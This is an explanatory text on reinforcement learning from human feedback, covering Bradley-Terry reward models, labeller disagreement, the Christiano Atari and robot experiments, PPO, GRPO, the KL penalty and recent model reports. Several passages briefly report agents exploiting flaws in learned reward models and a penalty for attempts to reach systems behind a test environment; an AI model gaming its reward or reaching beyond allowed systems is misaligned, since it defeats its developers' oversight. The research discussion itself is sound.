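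P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, uses the difference between two options' rewards to predict how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. The option with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred when the gap is 1, and a 95 per cent chance when it is 3. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

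To fit the model, the designer looks for rewards that make people's actual choices as likely as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and training reduces the average loss. Suppose 75 out of 100 people prefer A to B. If the model gives both the same reward, the average loss is 0.69. If it puts A ahead by 3, it does well on the 75 but pays heavily for the other 25, and the average rises to 0.80. The lowest possible average, 0.56, comes at a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, where the predicted probability is exactly 75 per cent. The fitted gap is simply the logarithm of the odds, which here are 3 to 1.

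Suppose 75 per cent of people also prefer B to C. The reward gap between B and C is then also 1.10, which puts A ahead of C by 2.20. The model therefore predicts that 90 per cent will prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

The model can also score an answer that appeared in no comparison, because it computes the score from the answer's content. The accuracy of the score depends on how closely the new answer resembles those that people have judged. The agent then trains on these scores.

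### One scale for everybody

The prediction of 90 per cent depends on Bradley-Terry's assumptions that everyone shares one scale for all answers and that any disagreement is random noise in people's choices. If instead three quarters of people always rank the answers A, B, C and the rest always rank them C, B, A, then 75 per cent still prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, but only 75 per cent prefer A to C. If each person is consistent, the first two figures are compatible with anything from 50 to 100 per cent for the third.

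More data would not fix the model. If the designer collects all three comparisons in equal numbers, the best fit has gaps of about 0.76 between neighbours. All three of its predictions are wrong: 68 per cent for A over B, 68 per cent for B over C, and 82 per cent for A over C.

Preferences can also be circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, people might prefer answer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity. If the majorities are equal, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so the model predicts indifference where people have clear preferences. The paper also cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of people behind a mixed set of labels, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more answers.

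Even when everyone shares one scale, comparisons don't determine its zero point. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the model cannot distinguish a good winner from one that is just less bad than the loser. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the example of two labellers who make identical comparisons and both call the winner "good", though one calls the loser "normal" and the other calls it "bad".

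A constant added to every reward does no harm when a language model gives one answer per question, but it can matter a great deal in a task that the agent can end. Suppose a reward model for the corridor robot gets every difference between rewards right but adds 2 to each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever is worth 20 and docking from cell 4 is worth 12, so the robot never docks.

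Comparisons also don't separate how strongly people feel from how reliably they choose. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, though hardly anyone cares much. Only 75 per cent prefer an answer that gives a safe dose of a medicine to one that gives a dangerous dose, because many don't notice the difference. The fitted reward gaps are 4.60 for the spelling and 1.10 for the dose, so an agent would gain about four times as much reward from fixing the spelling as from correcting the dose.

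Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, for models that give each answer an average reward and its own amount of noise. Multiplying all the rewards and all the noise by the same factor leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the scale.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two coarse labels to each answer on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the thresholds for these labels are rewards of 0 and 1, and the noise follows a bell curve. An answer that is judged acceptable 84 per cent of the time and good 16 per cent of the time then has an average reward of 0.5 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5. If the figures are 98 and 2 per cent, the average is the same but the spread is only 0.25, which means people disagree less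 about that answer. Fang and colleagues found that such labels improved their reward models, but they got the labels from other AI models, so it is not yet known whether people would supply them as consistently.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made comparisons practical for modern agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agents, even blacking out the score on the game screen, and then used that reward to grade the results.

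Three processes ran at the same time. The agent trained to maximise the reward model's current scores. The system sent pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, to a person who could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". It also continually refitted the reward model to the answers so far, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip. The model scored every step separately and added up the scores in a clip, so a single choice gave some information about all the steps in both clips.

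Christiano and colleagues made two notable changes to the basic method. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. This caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95 per cent. They also fitted several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most.

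With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. For the Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons. A typical answer took three to five seconds, so the human work took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. Each comparison in the games showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 of the agent's roughly 50 million steps, or 0.55 per cent. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

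The games were harder than the robot tasks. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved a good deal but never matched agents trained on the true score, even when a program that knew the score made the comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons outscored agents trained on the true score with the same kind of learning algorithm. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by chance, so it rarely scores, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

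Christiano and colleagues also tried goals for which no reward function existed. The best known is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and do it again. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an agent in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars much of the time after about 1,300.

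In the standard tasks, the contractors followed written rules. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. These results show that comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already spelled out. The backflip is better evidence that comparisons can convey what a person intends, because the goal existed only as an idea of what a backflip looks like. But the researchers judged the clips themselves, and the evidence of success is a set of videos.

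### Why the questions have to continue

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. Collecting all the comparisons at the start was one of the most harmful changes. Early clips show an agent that can barely play, so the reward model learns only the part of the goal that is visible in bad play. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

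Even a reward model from a finished, successful run can have such gaps. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine games by freezing such models and using them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels, and in three they did much worse because they found flaws in the frozen model. When labelling continues, a person can mark down behaviour that exploits a flaw soon after it appears. The reward model has to be accurate about the current agent's behaviour, which keeps changing as the agent learns.

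The choice of which pairs to compare mattered less than the theory suggests. Liu and colleagues explain that a comparison is most informative when the two options differ a lot in content and the outcome is uncertain. But Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed made results worse in some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random. In the robot tasks, fitting a reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting one to the exact true reward of each clip, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. In Atari, neither had a consistent advantage.

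People giving comparisons still tried to steer the agent, as Sophie's trainers had done with their rewards. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also marked the agent down for dying, although dying doesn't lower the game's score. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on simulated labels in three games and better in only one. Part of that difference arose because what people wanted didn't match what the score measures, so it isn't all evidence of poor labelling.

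### How well reward models predict people

Researchers usually test a reward model for language by giving it pairs of answers it has not seen and counting how often it scores the preferred one higher. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight established reward models. They scored between 85 and 95 per cent on RewardBench, a widely used test, and between 59 and 65 per cent on a test made from real people's preferences. The model with the lowest RewardBench score did best on the test of real people's preferences.

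RewardBench and the test of human preferences measure different things. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the human preference test, describes RewardBench as a set of pairs with checked labels, including working code paired with buggy code. A high score on RewardBench means that a model can often recognise a right answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can predict which of two acceptable answers someone will prefer.

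Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, even a perfect model can predict only 75 per cent of individual votes. But errors in the models also contribute. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models on the same pairs, leaving out ties. The public model predicted people's choices 57 per cent of the time for coding questions and 71 per cent for mathematics, while the proprietary model did so 74 and 88 per cent of the time. Human inconsistency therefore cannot explain all of the public model's errors on those pairs.

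The remaining weaknesses of reward models are easier to locate where answers can be checked. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a model can pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gets 25 per cent. The best of more than 100 models averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored over 96 per cent on safety but only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Another part of the test uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" well above any wrong answer but close to each other, since otherwise an agent would learn to favour one colour for no reason.

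Reward models also go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat product whose developers kept collecting comparisons as they released new versions. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5 per cent of the choices in that month's batch of stored conversations, but only 57.2 per cent in October's. After the developers added October's data, accuracy on the October batch rose to 72.1 per cent. For live chats, accuracy on later batches was between 50 and 55 per cent, close to guessing. Much the same problem arose in Pong, where the remedy was also to keep collecting comparisons.

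### When labellers disagree

If two out of three labellers prefer A, the designer has to decide how to record the result. Recording only the majority verdict treats A as a certain winner. The loss then keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so the model learns to be overconfident. Recording the share of votes leads to a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, which is more faithful to the votes. But a small gap can then mean either that people see little difference between the answers or that they hold strong and opposite views.

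Fang and colleagues compared the two choices on several sets of comparisons with split votes. On one set, MultiPref, majority labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7 to 75.9 per cent but lowered it on human preferences from 59.3 to 57.1 per cent. Choosing labels by RewardBench alone would therefore have produced a model that predicted human preferences less accurately. Across the sets, majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable.

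Careless labellers also distort the fit. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each labeller a reliability β, so that the probability of preferring A becomes σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). Suppose half the labellers are careful and half answer at random, but the designer fits a single model to everyone. If 90 per cent of the careful labellers prefer A, overall agreement is 70 per cent, and the fitted reward gap between A and B shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. If 99 per cent of them prefer A, overall agreement is 74.5 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 4.60 to 1.07. The second gap should be more than twice the first but is only about a quarter larger. Estimating β for each labeller helps, although one number per person is crude, since someone may judge poetry carefully but code poorly.

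For matters of taste, noisy labels may do less damage to training than to testing. In *CharacterFlywheel*, three people judged how engaging the replies in each pair were. The developers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three people agreed, another on all the votes, including contradictory ones, and a third on one randomly chosen vote per pair. Tested on unanimous pairs, all three models scored about 71 per cent, compared with 67 per cent before this training. Tested on single random votes, they scored between 59 and 60 per cent, hardly better than before, so the noisy test hid the improvement. The developers warn that questions of fact may need stricter agreement.

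It also matters who does the labelling. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used MultiPref to compare crowdworkers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs. The groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, but their votes ranked the six language models in the same order. The disagreement can still affect training, because a reward model learns from the individual pairs. The paper also estimates that the same disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86.

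A model of average taste also does not predict one person's taste very well, so a reward model can fit its labellers well and still pick the wrong answer for an individual user. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user, no model scored above 76 per cent in any subject area.

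## Training an agent to maximise the learned reward

A reward model only scores answers, so the developer has to train the language model on those scores to change how it behaves. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, such as a user's question, and the reward model scores each one. The training program then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with more prompts.

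This cycle is practical because people take no part in it. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on a language model, each update used 128 prompts with 16 answers to each. A labeller who spent one minute on each of the 2,048 answers would need about 34 hours per update.

In one way, a language model is easier to train than the corridor robot. Liu and colleagues explain that many RLHF methods treat each prompt separately and the whole answer as a single action. The model gets one score per answer, so it can't collect extra reward by repeating the same actions, and the discount factor has no effect.

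### Making good answers more likely

The usual update rule is a *policy gradient*. The program compares each answer's score with the score it expected for that prompt, and changes the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in proportion to the difference:

change in parameters ∝ A(y) × ∇ log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The advantage, A(y), is the score minus the expected score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this rule among the most common ways to improve a policy. COACH applied much the same rule to live feedback.

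Suppose the model writes four answers to a question, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the expected score is their average, 1, the advantages are 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The first answer becomes more likely and the last two less likely. The update doesn't reinforce the second answer, even though its score was positive, because that score was only average.

The two best-known algorithms of this kind, PPO and GRPO, differ in how they calculate the advantage, and *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes this as the only difference. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) typically trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the score. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, as in the example. If a critic had predicted 1.4 there, PPO would have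 given the first answer an advantage of 0.6 and the second −0.4. PPO was the main algorithm in early large RLHF systems, but Liu and colleagues list the extra network among the reasons for its high cost.

In its standard form, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes. The first answer's advantage then becomes 1.63 instead of 1. Dividing this way removes the size of the score differences. Scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 produce practically the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1, so a difference that people would barely notice can change the model as much as a serious one. Some recent systems, including those in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), omit the division.

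GRPO also has two limits that matter for control. If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The second limit is that all the *tokens* (words or parts of words) in an answer get the same advantage, so if the best of four answers contains a false sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely too, unless it also appears in answers that score badly.

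Both algorithms restrain each update with a technique from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). They divide a token's new probability by its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and *clip* this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once an update has raised the probability of a good token by 20 per cent, raising it further brings no benefit. Clipping doesn't limit the total change over many updates, so ten increases of 20 per cent each can still multiply a probability by about six.

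### The KL penalty

To limit the total movement, the textbook version of RLHF charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Without such a charge, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The goal is therefore to maximise

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(y)] is the average reward, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones:

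KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the model's probabilities for those answers have not changed. If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give a tenth of the time, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The optimal policy comes from multiplying each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026) includes a short proof that no other policy does as well. PPO and similar algorithms only approximate this solution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula but needs no separate reward model.

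Suppose a question has three possible answers. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the most probable answer has the lowest reward. With β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing these by their sum gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the results for a higher and a lower β.

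| | Reward | Start | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

The feedback is the same in all three cases, and β determines how far that feedback moves the model. At β = 2, the worst answer is still the most common, while at β = 0.5 the model gives the best answer about two thirds of the time. The solution for β = 1 doesn't give answer C every time because that policy would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30, which is worse than the 0.50 from not training at all.

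β also determines how much a majority counts. If 75 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, the fitted reward gap between them is ln 3. Suppose these are the only two answers and the starting model gives them equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives the preferred answer 75 per cent of the time, so its behaviour is as divided as the people were. With β = 0.5 the figure is 90 per cent, and with β = 0.1 the minority's answer practically disappears. A low β can thus turn a moderate preference into a nearly uniform habit.

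The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 may constrain the agent tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times any factor is zero. Language models rarely rule out a text completely, but a very small probability has much the same effect, since the program can only score answers that the model writes. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance, only about one group of 16 in every 60,000 will contain it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) makes this point in its title. A developer who wants behaviour that the starting model hardly ever shows will usually have to demonstrate it first.

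### Best-of-n selection

A developer can also use the reward model without training the language model. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers to a user's question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

With the three answers above and n = 4, the user sees answer C if at least one of the four attempts produces it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. The user sees answer A only if the model writes it all four times, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 0.13. That leaves 0.53 for answer B. Answer C, the best of the three, is as likely as it is after training with β = 1. With n = 16, its probability rises to 0.81.

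Best-of-n lets the developer change n or replace the reward model from one question to the next, and undo the change immediately. But each reply takes n times as much computation to write as one from a trained model, which writes only one answer. Best-of-n also depends only on the order of the scores. If a reward model gives too much weight to spelling but still ranks the answers correctly, best-of-n picks the right one, while training with the KL penalty would move the model too far. But Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward model ranks a bad answer first, a larger n makes the user more likely to see it.

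*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared best-of-n with the ideal KL-penalised policy, which it approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. A separate "gold" reward represented true quality. For both methods, the best gain in gold reward grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. If the gain is strictly proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41 per cent. More comparisons therefore help, but neither method makes up for having too few.

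### What a developer can adjust

The labels determine which outputs the reward model scores highly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists the data for one NVIDIA model's RLHF stage as a collection of helpfulness judgements, votes from a public site where users compare chatbots, and artificial examples about safety. A developer who wants different priorities can change this mixture or write new instructions for labellers. This is slow because the developer then has to refit the reward model and retrain the language model.

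Adjusting the reward itself is quicker. During the RLHF stage of Nemotron 3 Nano, the model's answers and especially its reasoning grew longer, although the reward model judged only the final answer. The developers added a bonus for brevity. Within each group of 16 responses, the shortest reasoning gained half a point over the longest, on a quality scale from 1 to 5, and the shortest answer gained the same over the longest answer. If one response scores 4.0 for quality but has the longest reasoning and answer, and another scores 3.8 but has the shortest of both, the second ends up 0.8 ahead. The developers report that verbosity fell by 30 per cent without any loss of accuracy.

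A developer can also write prohibitions into the reward. When Nemotron 3.5 Super was trained to use software tools, its reward was mainly the share of the task's criteria it met. Any attempt to reach the systems behind the test environment set the reward to −0.25, however good the rest of the work was.

Lowering β lets all of this feedback move the model further, but it doesn't change what the feedback favours. Developers can also move the model further by *resetting the reference*, which means finishing a round of training and measuring the next round's KL penalty from the new model. In the example, two rounds with β = 2 lead to the same probabilities as one round with β = 1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the general rule that k rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. In the paper's experiments,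 the reward model's scores agreed with the rule, but true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β. True reward therefore depends on how training reaches a given score, which the formula for the ideal policy cannot capture.

The choice of prompts determines which behaviour gets direct feedback. A model that trains only on requests for advice gets none about its poetry. Each prompt must also produce answers of different quality, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal scores. For tasks with checkable answers, Nemotron 3 Nano's developers removed any that the starting model always solved, and moved from easier to harder ones as training went on. When they picked tasks at random instead, the model became biased towards the easy ones and didn't learn the harder ones effectively.

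Finally, the developer decides when to stop training and collect new judgements. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on the verdicts of other language models, for tasks without checkable answers. The researchers used a separate set of prompts to find the best versions, which came after only 100 to 200 updates. Collecting new comparisons during training helped in Atari, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar practice for language models. NVIDIA's developers ran several rounds of RLHF for chat, looked for weaknesses after each round, and assembled new data to address them.

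### How training in 2025 and 2026 departs from the textbook

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls this "a common practice" and states that removing the penalty didn't destabilise training or lead to overoptimisation. Nemotron 3.5 Super and the small physics models in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) were also trained without it. However, *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* still used the penalty, with a coefficient β of 0.04.

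The evidence for dropping the penalty is strongest where a program can check the answer, because a correct check leaves few errors to exploit. It is less clear for rewards based on human taste. The study of language models as judges found that a KL penalty brought no improvement on tasks without checkable answers, but it stopped training after a few hundred updates at most, which may have partly served the same purpose as the penalty. With β at zero, the formula's ideal policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, so clipping, small steps and early stopping have to limit how far training moves towards that policy.

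Developers are also increasingly replacing the reward model that outputs a single number with a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores them. The one for Nemotron 3 Nano learned from human judgements, with a penalty for every point by which its scores differed from people's. Comparing all pairs among 16 answers would take 120 comparisons per prompt, so the developers arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes comparing every pair instead.

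The generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra can also follow written principles. If the developers notice a weakness after one round, they can give the model a new principle for the next round without refitting it. This avoids much of the delay of steering with labels, but it depends on the model interpreting the principle as its writers meant it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaces reward models that output a single number with *rubrics*, or lists of criteria, for tasks that a program cannot check. The language model itself judges answers against these rubrics, and it learns to write and judge answers at the same time. The developers call the scoring highly robust and say that it needs only a small set of human annotations. People thus influence training more through written criteria and less through individual comparisons. If the model misunderstands a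 criterion, it may make the same mistake both when writing answers and when judging them.

RLHF has also become one of several training stages. For mathematics, code and other work that can be checked, the reward now often comes from a test or a known answer. Liu and colleagues regard such rewards as a complement to human feedback, since they cannot capture qualities such as tone or helpfulness. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each trained more than ten specialist models and then combined them by *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist, or *teacher*, assigns to each token. One of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers was a chat model trained by RLHF. The judgements used to train its reward model therefore reach the final model only through that reward model and then the teacher, and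 either can distort them.

Distillation of this kind also depends on what the model already tends to write. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it raised Nemotron 3 Ultra's score from 31.0 to 44.4, closing about two thirds of the gap to the teacher's 51.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, while the teacher had 32.1. The developers attribute this small gain to the model rarely producing the kind of reasoning the teacher had learned, which left the teacher little useful to score. On office tasks, briefly training the model to imitate the teacher's training examples before distillation raised the score after distillation from 35.3 to 46.7.

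## Why the reward route became the most common

Most language models that learn from human preferences now do so through a reward. In the 2010s, researchers who taught agents with human feedback used it to guide the agent's exploration about as often as they used it as a reward. The advantages people usually cite for the reward route explain only part of its later success.

### Counts from before ChatGPT

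Several surveys group earlier systems by the part of the learning algorithm that feedback changes, so the systems in each group can be counted. Najar and Chetouani include such a list, as do Arzate Cruz and Igarashi. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) reviews 134 articles and groups some of them similarly. Some works appear under more than one heading, so the totals count listings rather than distinct works.

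| Survey | Period | Reward | Value | Policy | Exploration or single decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Najar and Chetouani | 1991–2020 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 42 |
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi | 2010–2019 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 22 |
| Li | 2011–2022 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 24 |

The reward route's share ranges from 21 to 36 per cent, with no clear lead in any of the three surveys. These figures are rough. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi chose works that covered all the main research directions, which tends to even out the numbers, and their table lists Sophie's Kitchen under both reward and exploration. Li's value column includes AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human help, and the exploration column includes a general model of human-computer collaboration from 1991. Still, a lead as large as today's would probably have appeared in at least one of the surveys.

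RLHF in its present form was even rarer. Of the 22 entries in Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's table, only the Atari and robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to comparisons of behaviour. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call reward shaping popular, but also cite evidence that guiding exploration is the most natural approach for people and needs the least data.

Najar and Chetouani call reward shaping "the standard approach", by which they seem to mean the traditional one, though it comes third in their table and they judge policy shaping to perform better overall. They are also describing human reward added to a task reward, whereas RLHF usually replaces the task reward. Bahrpeyma lists live human shaping and RLHF as separate families among twelve.

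Later reviews describe a different field but don't count systems by route. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 and found that comparisons had become the dominant form of feedback for language models, but developers can use comparisons with or without a reward. Kaufmann and colleagues write that training a policy directly on feedback was "almost not practiced for a long time". But their survey deliberately covers only methods with a reward model, and in 2020 *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* placed most work on comparisons in a field where the robot might compute a policy directly. Part of the disagreement is about words, since researchers differ on whether "preference-based reinforcement learning" includes learning a reward.

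### Six language-model reports from 2025 and 2026

For recent language models, the best public evidence is in developers' technical reports. The table shows how preferences enter training in six of them.

| Report | How preferences enter training | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Generative reward model | People's judgements of answers |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Reward model | Helpfulness judgements, public votes and artificial safety examples |
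| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Generative reward model for a chat teacher, then distillation | Data from several rounds of RLHF, plus written principles |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The model's own scores against written criteria | The criteria and a small set of human annotations |
| CharacterFlywheel | Reward model | Repeated comparisons of chat replies by people |
| Olmo 3 | Direct preference optimisation | Mostly pairs of answers from stronger and weaker AI models |

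Five of the six reports describe turning preferences into a reward. The sixth, on Olmo 3, describes training on preferences directly, then adding a later stage with rewards that come mostly from automatic checks. None describes relying on imitation alone. The sample is small, three of the reports are from NVIDIA, and the companies behind the strongest closed models publish far less detail. These reports support the claim that the reward route is now the usual one, but they aren't enough to calculate a reliable percentage.

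### Getting more from each judgement

The most obvious advantage of a fitted reward is that it saves human work. Cobot's users responded to about one action in 20, whereas people in the Atari experiments made one comparison for roughly every 9,000 steps. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a division of labour in which the judged behaviour trains the reward model, and the agent then uses the much larger amount of unjudged behaviour to improve and explore.

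*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a mathematical explanation of why RLHF can perform well with so little human feedback. It attributes this to the efficiency of reward learning itself, and contrasts that with an earlier explanation based on a bias in the human data.

However, this saving in labour comes from fitting a model, and the designer need not use the model's output as a reward. TAMER, for example, uses its model's predictions to choose the next action. The need to save labour is therefore a better explanation for why fitted models replaced live button-pressing than for why those models predict rewards.

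### Using existing algorithms

After converting feedback into a reward, a developer can use almost any reinforcement learning algorithm without changing it. Developers use both PPO and GRPO with rewards learned from human preferences, although PPO was not designed for language models and GRPO first appeared in work on mathematics.

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved that for a wide range of problems, learning from comparisons is barely harder than learning from rewards. This holds even though comparisons contain less information, since anyone who knows the rewards can work out the comparisons. Their method puts an interface between the people making the comparisons and the learning algorithm. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward for a run, the interface supplies a number, so the algorithm works as if a programmer had written the reward function.

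The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the human answers so far. For each new run, it calculates the difference in reward between that run and a fixed reference run under each candidate. If the candidates nearly agree, the interface returns their estimate of the difference without asking a person. Otherwise, it requests repeated human comparisons of the two runs, uses the share of votes to estimate the difference in reward, and discards candidates that fit the results badly.

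Suppose three candidate reward functions estimate the difference in reward between a new run and the reference as 1.0, 1.1 and −0.5. They disagree, so the interface collects 100 human comparisons, and 75 favour the new run. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means a difference of 1.10, which rules out the third candidate. For a later run, the other two candidates give 2.00 and 2.05. If the interface tolerates disagreements of up to 0.1, it can return either figure without collecting more comparisons.

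Wang and colleagues show that an agent trained this way needs no more practice than one that receives rewards directly, provided its algorithm can tolerate small errors in the reward. The number of human comparisons is at most roughly proportional to

d² / (α²g²)

where d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are and g is the reward error that the algorithm can tolerate. The amount of practice does not appear in the formula. An agent that needs ten million runs therefore has the same limit on human comparisons as one that needs ten thousand, if d, α and g are the same. Sending every run to a person would instead make the human work grow with the agent's practice, and training would have to stop repeatedly to wait for answers.

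The remaining term, α, is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into choice probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model the slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. When almost everyone chooses the same option, the slope is small and the votes provide little information about how much better that option is. If the largest reward gap is 3, α is about 0.045. If it is 5, α falls to about 0.0066, which raises the limit on comparisons by a factor of 46.

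Perfectly consistent people would create an even worse problem. Suppose they always prefer outcome A to B and B to C, and the agent must choose between a certain B and an even chance of A or C. If A has a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0, the gamble averages 0.5, so B is the better choice if its reward is 0.9 and the worse one if its reward is 0.1. People would express the same preferences in both cases, so no number of comparisons could show which option is better. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify in such cases, and also when the designer doesn't know how differences in reward affect people's choices.

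If preferences are circular, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can represent them. In that case, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that people would prefer to any other at least half the time. If the three majorities are equal, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Finding it generally means solving a two-player game, so an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm is not enough.

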